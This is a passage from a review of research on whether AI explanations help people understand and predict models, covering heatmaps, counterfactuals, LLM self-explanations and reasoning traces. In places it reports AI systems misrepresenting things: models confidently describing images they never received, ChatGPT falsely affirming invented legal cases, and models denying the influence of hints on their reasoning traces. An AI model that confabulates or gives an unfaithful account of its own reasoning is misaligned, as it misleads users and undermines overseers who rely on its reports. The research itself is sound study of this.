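An earlier experiment used explanations that did contain evidence of the defect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. One model had learned to rely on the background of the picture instead of the dog, and its heatmaps showed this. Most participants noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but their median rating of whether the company should sell the model was still 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the type of heatmap, and some recommended selling it. They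 rejected models more firmly when the predicted breeds were wrong. People can therefore miss a defect, or fail to act on it, even when an explanation shows it.

### Newer vision-language models

No one seems to have directly replicated the study with newer vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The closest follow-up is *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), in which participants judged a model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user would have to.

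In one of their studies, participants judged each answer before and after reading the model's explanation. For one set of photographs, they were unsure about 71% of the answers before and 24% after. When they did make a judgement, they were right about 60% of the time both before and after. This result is closer to the illusion of explanatory depth than the ratings in the 2024 study, because people who say they are unsure are describing their own knowledge.

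That still doesn't prove overconfidence. Someone who is right 60% of the time has some reason to give an answer, and the study didn't ask participants how sure they were. Participants also had more time to think before their second judgement, and no group made a second judgement without seeing an explanation. The study also tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is possible without understanding the model.

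Seeing the image probably makes a large difference. In another study by He and colleagues, people who had only the answer and the explanation accepted 61% of the wrong answers, whereas Sieker and colleagues' participants, who could see the image, recognised about 90% of wrong answers. He and colleagues then added a score for each explanation, based on how many of its details another model could confirm in the image and how well it ruled out other answers. With this score, people accepted 45% of the wrong answers, and the accuracy of their judgements rose from 59% to 70%. A random score left accuracy at 60%, so people benefited from the information in the score and not just from seeing a number.

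Newer models still make up colours. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, gave three small vision-language models grey images of 708 kinds of object and asked what colour each object was in the image. The models correctly answered "grey" for only 15% to 23% of the objects. This may be partly because image encoders associate objects with their usual colours. A simple classifier could identify an object's usual colour from an encoder's internal representation of a grey image at least 40% of the time, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

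Larger models can also fail to mention that an input is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, more than 60% of the time, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described images they had not been given. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran a test that more closely resembles the broken camera. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, either the poster or the plot summary of a film and asked for its genres. They also asked each model what it would answer if it had both. Supplying the missing input typically changed about 70% of the answers, but the models typically predicted a change for less than 10%. A model that has lost an input is therefore unlikely to warn its user that the loss matters. None of these three studies tested users, so they don't show whether people would notice the problem, or whether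 a model's text helps people predict its behaviour.

Asking a model about its weaknesses in advance may not help much either. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) had models predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading text. The predictions of 26 open models were right only 52% of the time about which of two kinds of task a model would do worse on, where guessing would give 50%. Using the average accuracy of other models instead gave the right answer 94% of the time. Someone who wants to know what a vision-language model is bad at would learn more from other models' test results than from asking the model.

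## Language models that explain their own answers

When a language model explains an answer, a user may hope the explanation will help her predict how the model will answer her next question. Researchers test this with a simulation task, in which users read the explanation and then predict the model's answer to a modified version of the original question.

### A sandwich in Casablanca

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use this test on explanations in ordinary language. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, that people there don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.

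A language model then wrote related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A person read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and inferred how GPT-4 would answer the new question. The explanation clearly implied another yes, but GPT-4 then answered no, so the explanation was sensible but would have led a reader to the wrong prediction.

People skipped about four in ten of the new questions because the explanation didn't imply an answer. On the rest, they predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 81% of the time when it had reasoned before answering (a chain-of-thought explanation) and 84% when it had answered first and explained afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). These scores are hard to judge because nobody made predictions without an explanation. The models answered about three-quarters of the original questions correctly, so someone who ignored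 the explanations and gave the true answers might have done nearly as well.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well an explanation predicted the model's other answers. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39, so noise doesn't fully explain this result. Plausibility is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's other answers will be consistent with its explanation.

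### Predictions with and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) adds the missing comparison. Hong and Roth collected both kinds of explanation from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Predictors first saw a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and in a second phase they also saw the explanation.

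Hong and Roth suspected that the result would depend on how the question changed, so they used seven methods. In three of them, one of the language models wrote a new question. The other four edited the original question:

- One method replaces a key word, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Another changes a word for quantity or likelihood, for instance from "all birds" to "some birds".
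- A third adds one or two relevant facts.
- The last reverses an assumption so that the correct answer should flip. The top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, for example, but would it if sea level were 4,000 metres higher?

Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers. They had to choose yes or no every time, even if they were guessing.

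| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new one | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new one | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new one | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Different key word | 76% | 80% |
| Different quantity or likelihood | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

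Predictions were two percentage points more accurate with the explanations, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. That difference could easily be chance. For example, 58 predictions might have changed for the better between the two phases and 43 for the worse. Tossing a coin 101 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

With explanations, people's average confidence that they could work out GPT-4's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. If we take 1 to mean a pure guess and 5 to mean certainty, they expected to get 78% right without explanations and 92% with them. Other conversions would give different figures, but only a strange one would make confidence rise as little as accuracy did. The explanations seem to have strongly amplified the illusion of explanatory depth.

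Some of the rise in confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations always came second, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The instructions also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although GPT-4 had written it about the original question. Anyone who took the instructions literally had a good reason to feel more confident.

The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help. One volunteer read in an explanation that a national programme gives eligible students free or cheap lunches, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question about school lunches. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they didn't mention. This may be why people did worse than chance on questions that reversed an assumption, where expecting GPT-4 to repeat its first answer would often be a mistake. An explanation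 could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led a volunteer to wrongly expect GPT-4 to call police work dangerous.

### Language models as predictors

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. These gains are far larger than the volunteers', but the models, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

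GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-3.5's answers to questions that GPT-3.5 had written. With chain-of-thought explanations, its score rose from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because it attempted 76% of the questions instead of 61%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 73% to 77%. If it had guessed at random on the rest, its score would have risen from 64% to 70%, a gain of 6 points instead of 14. The language models are also a poor substitute for people here, since their yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

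Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem of declined guesses by using predictors that always had to choose. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the judgement for a similar case that differed in one or two facts. Mayne and colleagues reported the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

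(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

Explanations helped with every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. Hong and Roth's volunteers achieved 5% by the same formula. These results show that an explanation can contain useful information about a model even if human readers gain little from it. They don't prove that people get less out of explanations than language models do, because the two studies used different questions and models.

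Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation does not describe how the model reached its answer. If a user asks why a model answered that Paris is the capital of France, the model runs again and generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer, one word or part of a word at a time. To explain how it reached "Paris", the model would have to use the internal values or training data involved, and Sarkar argues that it has no access to these when it writes the explanation. Asking for the answer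 and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this, though it may improve the answer.

Sarkar calls a language model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. A Shapley value can also mislead, but it has a definite relation to the model's behaviour because software calculates it by running the model on different inputs.

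Users may mistakenly treat an exoplanation as a check on the answer. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had falsely answered that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

If Sarkar is right, a reader can't learn from an explanation how the model produced its answer, but may still learn something about its other answers. Similarly, someone who can't explain why she dislikes a film may invent a reason, and it may still help a friend guess which other films she will dislike. A model whose explanation mentions that Moroccans rarely eat pork will often give other answers that fit this, because the same training produced them all, although its answer to the pork belly question did not fit.

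One result in Mayne and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Sarkar's position. A model's own explanations helped predict its judgements better than explanations by other models that had made the same judgement, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The cause may be more modest, since an explanation can show which facts and principles a model tends to use without describing how it reached any one answer.

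Sarkar's argument also applies less well to a reasoning trace, because the model generates its answer with the trace already in its context. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether traces affect answers by inserting hints into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so traces are more than a commentary on a decision the model has already made. But when asked about the hints' influence, the models systematically failed to acknowledge it, which fits Sarkar's view of explanations given after the answer.

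Even a trace that can influence the answer may leave out how the model reached it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing its trace. On multiple-choice questions, they were right 88% of the time on average across the trace, and on easier questions they could often read the answer early on. The rest of such a trace may largely be reasoning towards an answer the model has already settled on. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong number. In 434 of them, a reader could not have derived the number from the visible text, for example because the trace described counting without doing any, or contradicted the answer.

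### How people read traces

People seem to see a line of argument in a reasoning trace that differs from the way the model uses the text. They naturally assume that each step follows from the ones before it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people to identify which steps in a trace influenced later ones, and checked their answers against counterfactual measurements of the model. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority's choice was still right only 42% of the time.

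Some traces don't give readers a feeling of understanding, though. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw traces of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as less comprehensible and predictable than summaries or post-hoc explanations of the same traces, and as the most tiring to read. Yet the raw traces worked best for training other models. A summary or explanation of a trace may therefore be more likely to create an illusion of explanatory depth than the trace itself.

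### Judging whether the answer is right

Many users care more about whether to believe a model's answer than about predicting the model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high school graduates R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they probably knew too little to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw a trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

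| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, which is the effect an informative explanation should have. They judged as accurately as people who saw both sides.

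The format with arguments for and against is still promising, because it most reduced acceptance of wrong answers while also raising acceptance of right ones. Sarkar recommended something similar in 2024, with a disclaimer that the arguments don't explain the model's behaviour. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of less than about 10 points in the last column could be chance, and no group differed from the answer-only group by that much.

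After judging each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but 56.5% of the full traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after seeing R1's answers, so the arguments couldn't have described how R1 reached those answers. People can evidently feel that they understand a model's reasoning after reading an explanation that another model made up.

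People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. A feeling of understanding may have made them less critical, but people rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

People may also prefer formats that are worse for finding mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the texts. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also more often led them to report errors in reasoning that had none.

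### Judging one's own work

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied how well people judge their own performance when a model helps them solve problems. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Each person could chat with a model, which gave just an answer, an answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full reasoning trace with a button to reveal the answer. The models got only five of the ten problems right. Afterwards, people estimated how many problems they had solved, and expected a bonus if their estimate was exact.

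| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time for the study | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

The first two groups give the cleanest comparison because both used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the AI more but did not help them solve more problems. The experiment was large enough to make this result informative, with a margin of error from about 0.4 fewer problems solved to 0.2 more. People with summaries took 16 minutes longer, partly because they answered extra questions about the reasoning.

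The summaries did not clearly make people more overconfident. People who saw only answers overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems, and the summary group overestimated theirs by 1.96, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.55). As with the loan-risk model, much of the overestimation occurred even when people saw no explanation.

People with full traces overestimated themselves most, by 2.44 problems. Their estimates were no higher than the other groups', but they solved fewer problems. The traces may not be the cause, because this group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see its answer. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, so the experimenters couldn't use it for this group. The two models scored equally on the ten problems but may have differed in how clearly they wrote or which problems they got wrong.

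Fernandes and colleagues also examined why traces were linked to overestimation. People with traces or summaries trusted the AI more and found the chat more interesting and exciting. In a mediation analysis that included both trust and interest and excitement, only interest and excitement predicted overestimation. The effect was small, at about 0.14 problems. People also rated their trust and enjoyment after estimating their scores, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy the chat more.

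People's accounts of how they used the AI suggest another reason the traces didn't help. About 35% of those with full traces and 28% of those with summaries said they mainly took their answers from the model. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. Someone who copied every answer from the model would have solved five problems, slightly fewer than the average person with a full trace.

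## Explanations that did improve predictions of a model

In several experiments, people who saw explanations predicted a model better than people who didn't, so explanations can improve more than the feeling of understanding. In one of the newest, on house prices, counterfactual explanations reportedly improved both understanding and trust, but the evidence is stronger for trust.

### House prices

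In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online workers estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI, a random forest that used ten facts about each house, such as its living area and number of bathrooms. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and another also saw Shapley values. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which described changes that would have made the AI predict €50,000 less. A point counterfactual gives a single value for each fact, such as 95 m² of living space instead of 120, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 88 to 102 m².

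In the first 20 rounds, people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned what it was. In the next 20, they saw only the facts about the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw both figures and the explanation. In the last 30, they chose whether they or the AI should make the estimate. They got no feedback in these rounds, but larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

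| Compared with no explanation | Shapley values | Point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the true price, in standard deviations | −0.10 (*p* = 0.16) | −0.12 (*p* = 0.08) | −0.16 (*p* < 0.05) |
| Error in predicting the AI | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Choosing the AI, with all facts visible | No significant change | No significant change | More often (*p* < 0.01) |

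Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are better than the other explanations for both understanding and trust. However, people given intervals did not estimate prices significantly better than people given the other explanations, and the difference between intervals and points was only 0.04 standard deviations. The task also asked for the true price while the AI's prediction was on the screen, so someone who trusted the AI more could have stayed closer to its prediction and done better without understanding the AI. No explanation helped in the study's simulation task, where people had to predict the AI's output.

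The effect on reliance was large. The coefficient of 3.99 means intervals multiplied a given person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54, though the difference between group averages is probably much smaller. Relying on the AI was usually sensible, because people made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But when the experimenters hid three of the ten facts, intervals no longer made a significant difference.

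### The limit for driving

Point counterfactuals did improve predictions in an earlier experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022). In it, 127 people predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five facts such as the person's weight and how much they had drunk. After each of 40 practice predictions, everyone saw the app's answer. One group also read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Another group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without explanations or feedback.

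Over both phases, people who read counterfactuals got 63.6% of predictions right, compared with 59.0% for those who read only the outcome (*p* = 0.003), a difference of about two predictions in every 40. People who read causes got 61.4% right, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

Unlike the cause, the counterfactual shows people where the app's answer changes for John, who is over the limit with 4 units and under it with 3. It also gives them the app's answer for an extra case, so some of the gain may come from seeing more examples. A house price has no such dividing line, which may be one reason why counterfactuals didn't help people predict the AI in the other study.

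### Comparing a heatmap with one's own explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed an account of how people get from a heatmap to a prediction. People start by expecting the AI to give the answer they would give. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and a close match makes that answer seem more likely. In the formula, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly a poor match counts against an answer:

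belief after the heatmap ∝ belief before × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a quill beside it, and a user is 80% sure that the AI will answer "toaster". The heatmap mostly covers the quill, so its similarity to the map she would draw for "quill" is 0.8, and its similarity to the one she would draw for "toaster" is 0.3. If λ is 4, her belief that the AI answered "quill" rises from 20% to 65%. The same process can mislead her when the AI is right for an odd reason. If the AI answered "toaster" but the heatmap's similarity is 0.6 to her "quill" map and 0.5 to her "toaster" map, her belief that it answered "toaster" falls from 80% to 73%.

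To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given, and one of the two was always the true label. Forty-one people did this without heatmaps and 46 with them. To provide the maps needed for the comparison, other participants marked the parts of each photograph that they thought mattered for a label.

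People without heatmaps chose the true label 73% of the time, so they often failed to predict the classifier's mistakes. Heatmaps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right, though the loss could be due to chance. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of this correlation comes from using the control group's answers as the starting beliefs, but adding the comparison of heatmaps significantly improved the predictions (*p* = 0.006).

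The classifier's high error rate made the heatmaps look more useful than they might be with a more accurate classifier. If the gain of 14 points and the loss of 3 held for other classifiers, heatmaps would improve predictions overall only for those that were wrong on more than about 18% of images.

### Predicting after the heatmap has gone

Yang and colleagues left the heatmap on the screen while people made their predictions. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed heatmaps only during training, so people had to learn something they could apply to new images. Their experiments had 1,150 participants and used three tasks, each with a different classifier. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third labelled everyday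 photographs, which Colin and colleagues chose so that half of its labels were wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are methods of making heatmaps. The uninformative map marked whatever stood out in the image, regardless of what the classifier used.

| Shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
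|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

The large gain for huskies and wolves is good evidence that people learned how the classifier worked. Once they noticed that it relied on the background, they could apply this rule to every new picture. The uninformative map did not help, so merely seeing coloured areas did not cause the gain.

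For everyday photographs, neither method clearly helped. Yang and colleagues found that heatmaps help people recognise a classifier's mistakes, but that is a different task. A user who can see from a heatmap that the classifier relied on the quill only has to work out one answer. To predict its next mistake without a heatmap, she would need to know why it relied on the quill.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps for images and found that the heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a bug. When people had to predict the AI's output, no study found that heatmaps helped consistently. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without heatmaps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some studies found different effects in different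 conditions.

### Advice with and without a reason

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 Americans learned to choose the best age at which to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later means larger monthly payments but fewer years of them. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages according to a calculator. One group got no explanation. Another got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 gives this person the most money in the long run. The third got what Shymanski and colleagues call an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger payments.

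Everyone then answered ten new scenarios without explanations.

| | No explanation | Empty | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations led to clearly better test answers than empty ones (*p* = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, at *p* = 0.07 for the size of the errors and *p* = 0.04 for the bonus people earned. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so errors of four and eight years earned the same bonus. Empty explanations were about as useful as no explanation.

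People liked the AI agent equally well whether its explanations were empty or actionable. Shymanski and colleagues take this as a warning against judging explanations by satisfaction. The warning is fair, since two of the three statements in that rating were about enjoyment. The three statements about explanatory power come closer to measuring felt understanding. One, for example, was about whether the explanations helped people understand the scenarios better. On these statements, people rated actionable explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher than empty ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). Test errors differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the two kinds of explanation.

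People who gave higher ratings of explanatory power also tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error size. They had seen their errors before giving the ratings, so this doesn't prove that they could sense how much they had learned. The group without explanations didn't rate explanatory power, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation strengthened the illusion.

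### What the successful designs share

The useful explanations gave people something they could apply to the next case, such as the number of drinks at which the app's answer changes or the reason a long life favours claiming late. Changing only the display seems to matter less. In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, heatmaps and bar charts of the same word scores did not lead to significantly different predictions.

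Thresholds are most useful for predicting a model when people can look at them. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a model would classify wines or mushrooms. People who had learned a decision tree with explicit thresholds predicted 79% of mushrooms and 75% of wines correctly when they could see the tree, but 64% of each when they couldn't. Hiding the explanation did not significantly change the accuracy of people who had learned a weight for each fact.

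The tree also worked less well when people had to change one fact about a wine to change the model's answer. People given the tree succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 44% for people who had learned weights. The tree only approximated the model, so crossing one of its thresholds did not always change the model's answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who had failed questions about the explanations, so these figures come from people who were good at reading them.

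Feedback was another common feature, but it isn't enough by itself. In the experiment with shaded curves, Baer and colleagues told everyone the AI's answer after each of 20 practice predictions. With fully accurate shading, the group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh prediction, but with less accurate shading it never was. The house-price study also gave feedback on the AI's predictions, and explanations still didn't help people predict them.

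The test cases were also close to the explained ones. The same rule about the background applied to every husky and wolf, and the same trade-off to every pension. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, model self-explanations helped other language models predict a judgement on a new case that differed from the explained one in only one or two facts. By contrast, the loan applicants in John-Mathews's experiment had to predict the effect of life insurance from a chart that didn't mention it. None of these experiments varied only the closeness of the cases, so its importance is a plausible guess.

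### Better predictions and overestimation

Most of these studies can't show whether people also overestimated what they had learned, because Röber and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Colin and colleagues judged understanding by performance and did not compare it with people's ratings of their own understanding of the model.

In Warren and colleagues' study, people who read counterfactuals predicted better than the control group but were not significantly more satisfied (*p* = 0.37) or trusting (*p* = 0.10). *Transferable XAI* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 400 people who learned to estimate health risks or air pollution. Explanations of a second, related task helped people estimate the output of a simple formula that approximated the AI. Ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly, and ratings of helpfulness rose for air pollution but not for health risks. These results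 don't look like amplification, but someone can be dissatisfied with an explanation and still overestimate her understanding.

Baer and colleagues asked people directly whether they understood how the AI worked. The table compares the groups with the least and most accurate shading.

| | Least accurate shading | Fully accurate shading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they understood how the AI works | 37% | 59% |
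| Predicted at least 16 of 20 correctly | 0% | 45% |
| Named the right rule | 4% | 27% |

Accurate shading raised the share of people who predicted the AI well more than the share who felt they understood it. But more people still felt they understood the AI than predicted it well, and more than twice as many felt they understood it as could name its rule. The table can't show how much anyone overestimated their understanding, because ratings and test scores use different units.

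## Asking a chatbot how something works

People who ask ChatGPT how a zipper works would have searched the internet before chatbots existed. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in *Searching for Explanations* that such searches make people feel they could explain more, even about things they haven't looked up.

### Searching the internet

In one of nine experiments, some participants searched for a web page that explained how a zipper works, while others read the same text without searching. Both groups then rated from 1 to 7 how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

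The other experiments tested simpler explanations. To check whether searchers were counting what they could look up as well as what they knew, Fisher and colleagues asked people to pick the brain scan that would match their own brain while they answered such questions. Searchers picked scans showing more activity. Searching did not raise people's ratings of how well they could answer questions about their own lives, which suggests that it does not make them more confident about everything. Ratings rose even when a search failed to find an answer, but not when people got a direct link to the page. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own.

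Earlier researchers did not score anyone's answers, so the people who searched the internet may have been overconfident, or those who didn't may have been too modest. In a later experiment with 184 people, researchers compared people's ratings with their answers. People who used the internet overestimated themselves by more than people who didn't, and the overestimate was larger before they answered than afterwards. *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* reports the same difference among 166 people. Their judgements also became more accurate when the experimenters aligned participants' standards for a good answer. Some of the overestimation may therefore be a disagreement about what counts as a good explanation.

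Replications have mostly succeeded. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) again found, across four experiments, that people who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who only read them. The pictures on web pages did not account for the difference. But people who saw a list of search results with previews, without searching, were as confident as the searchers. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge.

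### The same text from a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment that tested whether asking a chatbot has a similar effect. Aslanov and Felmer (2025) presented the same experiment in a conference poster, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*. They used ChatGPT to write detailed answers to four general-knowledge questions, including how zippers work, and randomly split 102 university students into three groups. The first group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions, and it gave the prepared answers. The second group read the same answers on a screen without knowing where they came from, and the third read nothing.

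Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written. The second rating was lower than the first. The drop was largest in the chatbot group, exceeding the readers' by 0.54 points (*p* = 0.03) and that of the students who got nothing by 0.90 points (*p* < 0.001). The chatbot group also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the readers did.

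Both groups had identical texts, so the difference between them must come from how they got the material. If one group had used ordinary ChatGPT and the other an encyclopedia, the chatbot users might have overestimated themselves because ChatGPT's answers were smoother or left out the difficult parts. They might also have written worse explanations because they had worse material.

The difference could still come from typing questions, reading the answers in a chat window or knowing that ChatGPT had supplied them, none of which applied to the readers. A group that read the texts under the label "written by ChatGPT" would show whether knowing the source is enough. The experiment was also small, with about 34 students per group, and the margin of error for the 0.54-point difference runs from about 0.05 to 1.03.

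A larger drop can arise in two ways, as these invented ratings show.

| | Predicted rating | Rating of what they wrote | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot users, if asking makes people more confident | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot users, if asking makes their explanations worse | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In both cases, the chatbot users overestimate their understanding by more than the readers do, but only in the first does asking a chatbot make people feel they understand more. The shorter and less accurate explanations suggest that the second case applies at least in part. If so, the students failed to notice how little they had learned, which is a different problem from a chatbot making them feel they understood more.

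The chatbot group may also have tried less hard. Students first rated the explanation they could give, then the one they wrote. A student who could write a 6 but makes little effort and writes a 4 shows a two-point drop without having misjudged her understanding.

Chatbot users sometimes notice that they have learned less. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes experiments in which people learned about a topic from a language model or from a web search and then wrote advice on it. Those who used the language model wrote shorter and more generic advice, and they also felt they had learned less.

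### Confidence about other questions

Aslanov and Felmer asked students about things they had just read about, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked about unrelated things. Chatbots seem to have the opposite effect when the questions are unrelated. In two experiments completed in 2026, with 223 students at the University of New Hampshire and 290 online participants, one group used ChatGPT to find the answers to some questions while another considered the answers without help. When both groups then saw new, unrelated questions, the ChatGPT group was less confident that it could explain the answers.

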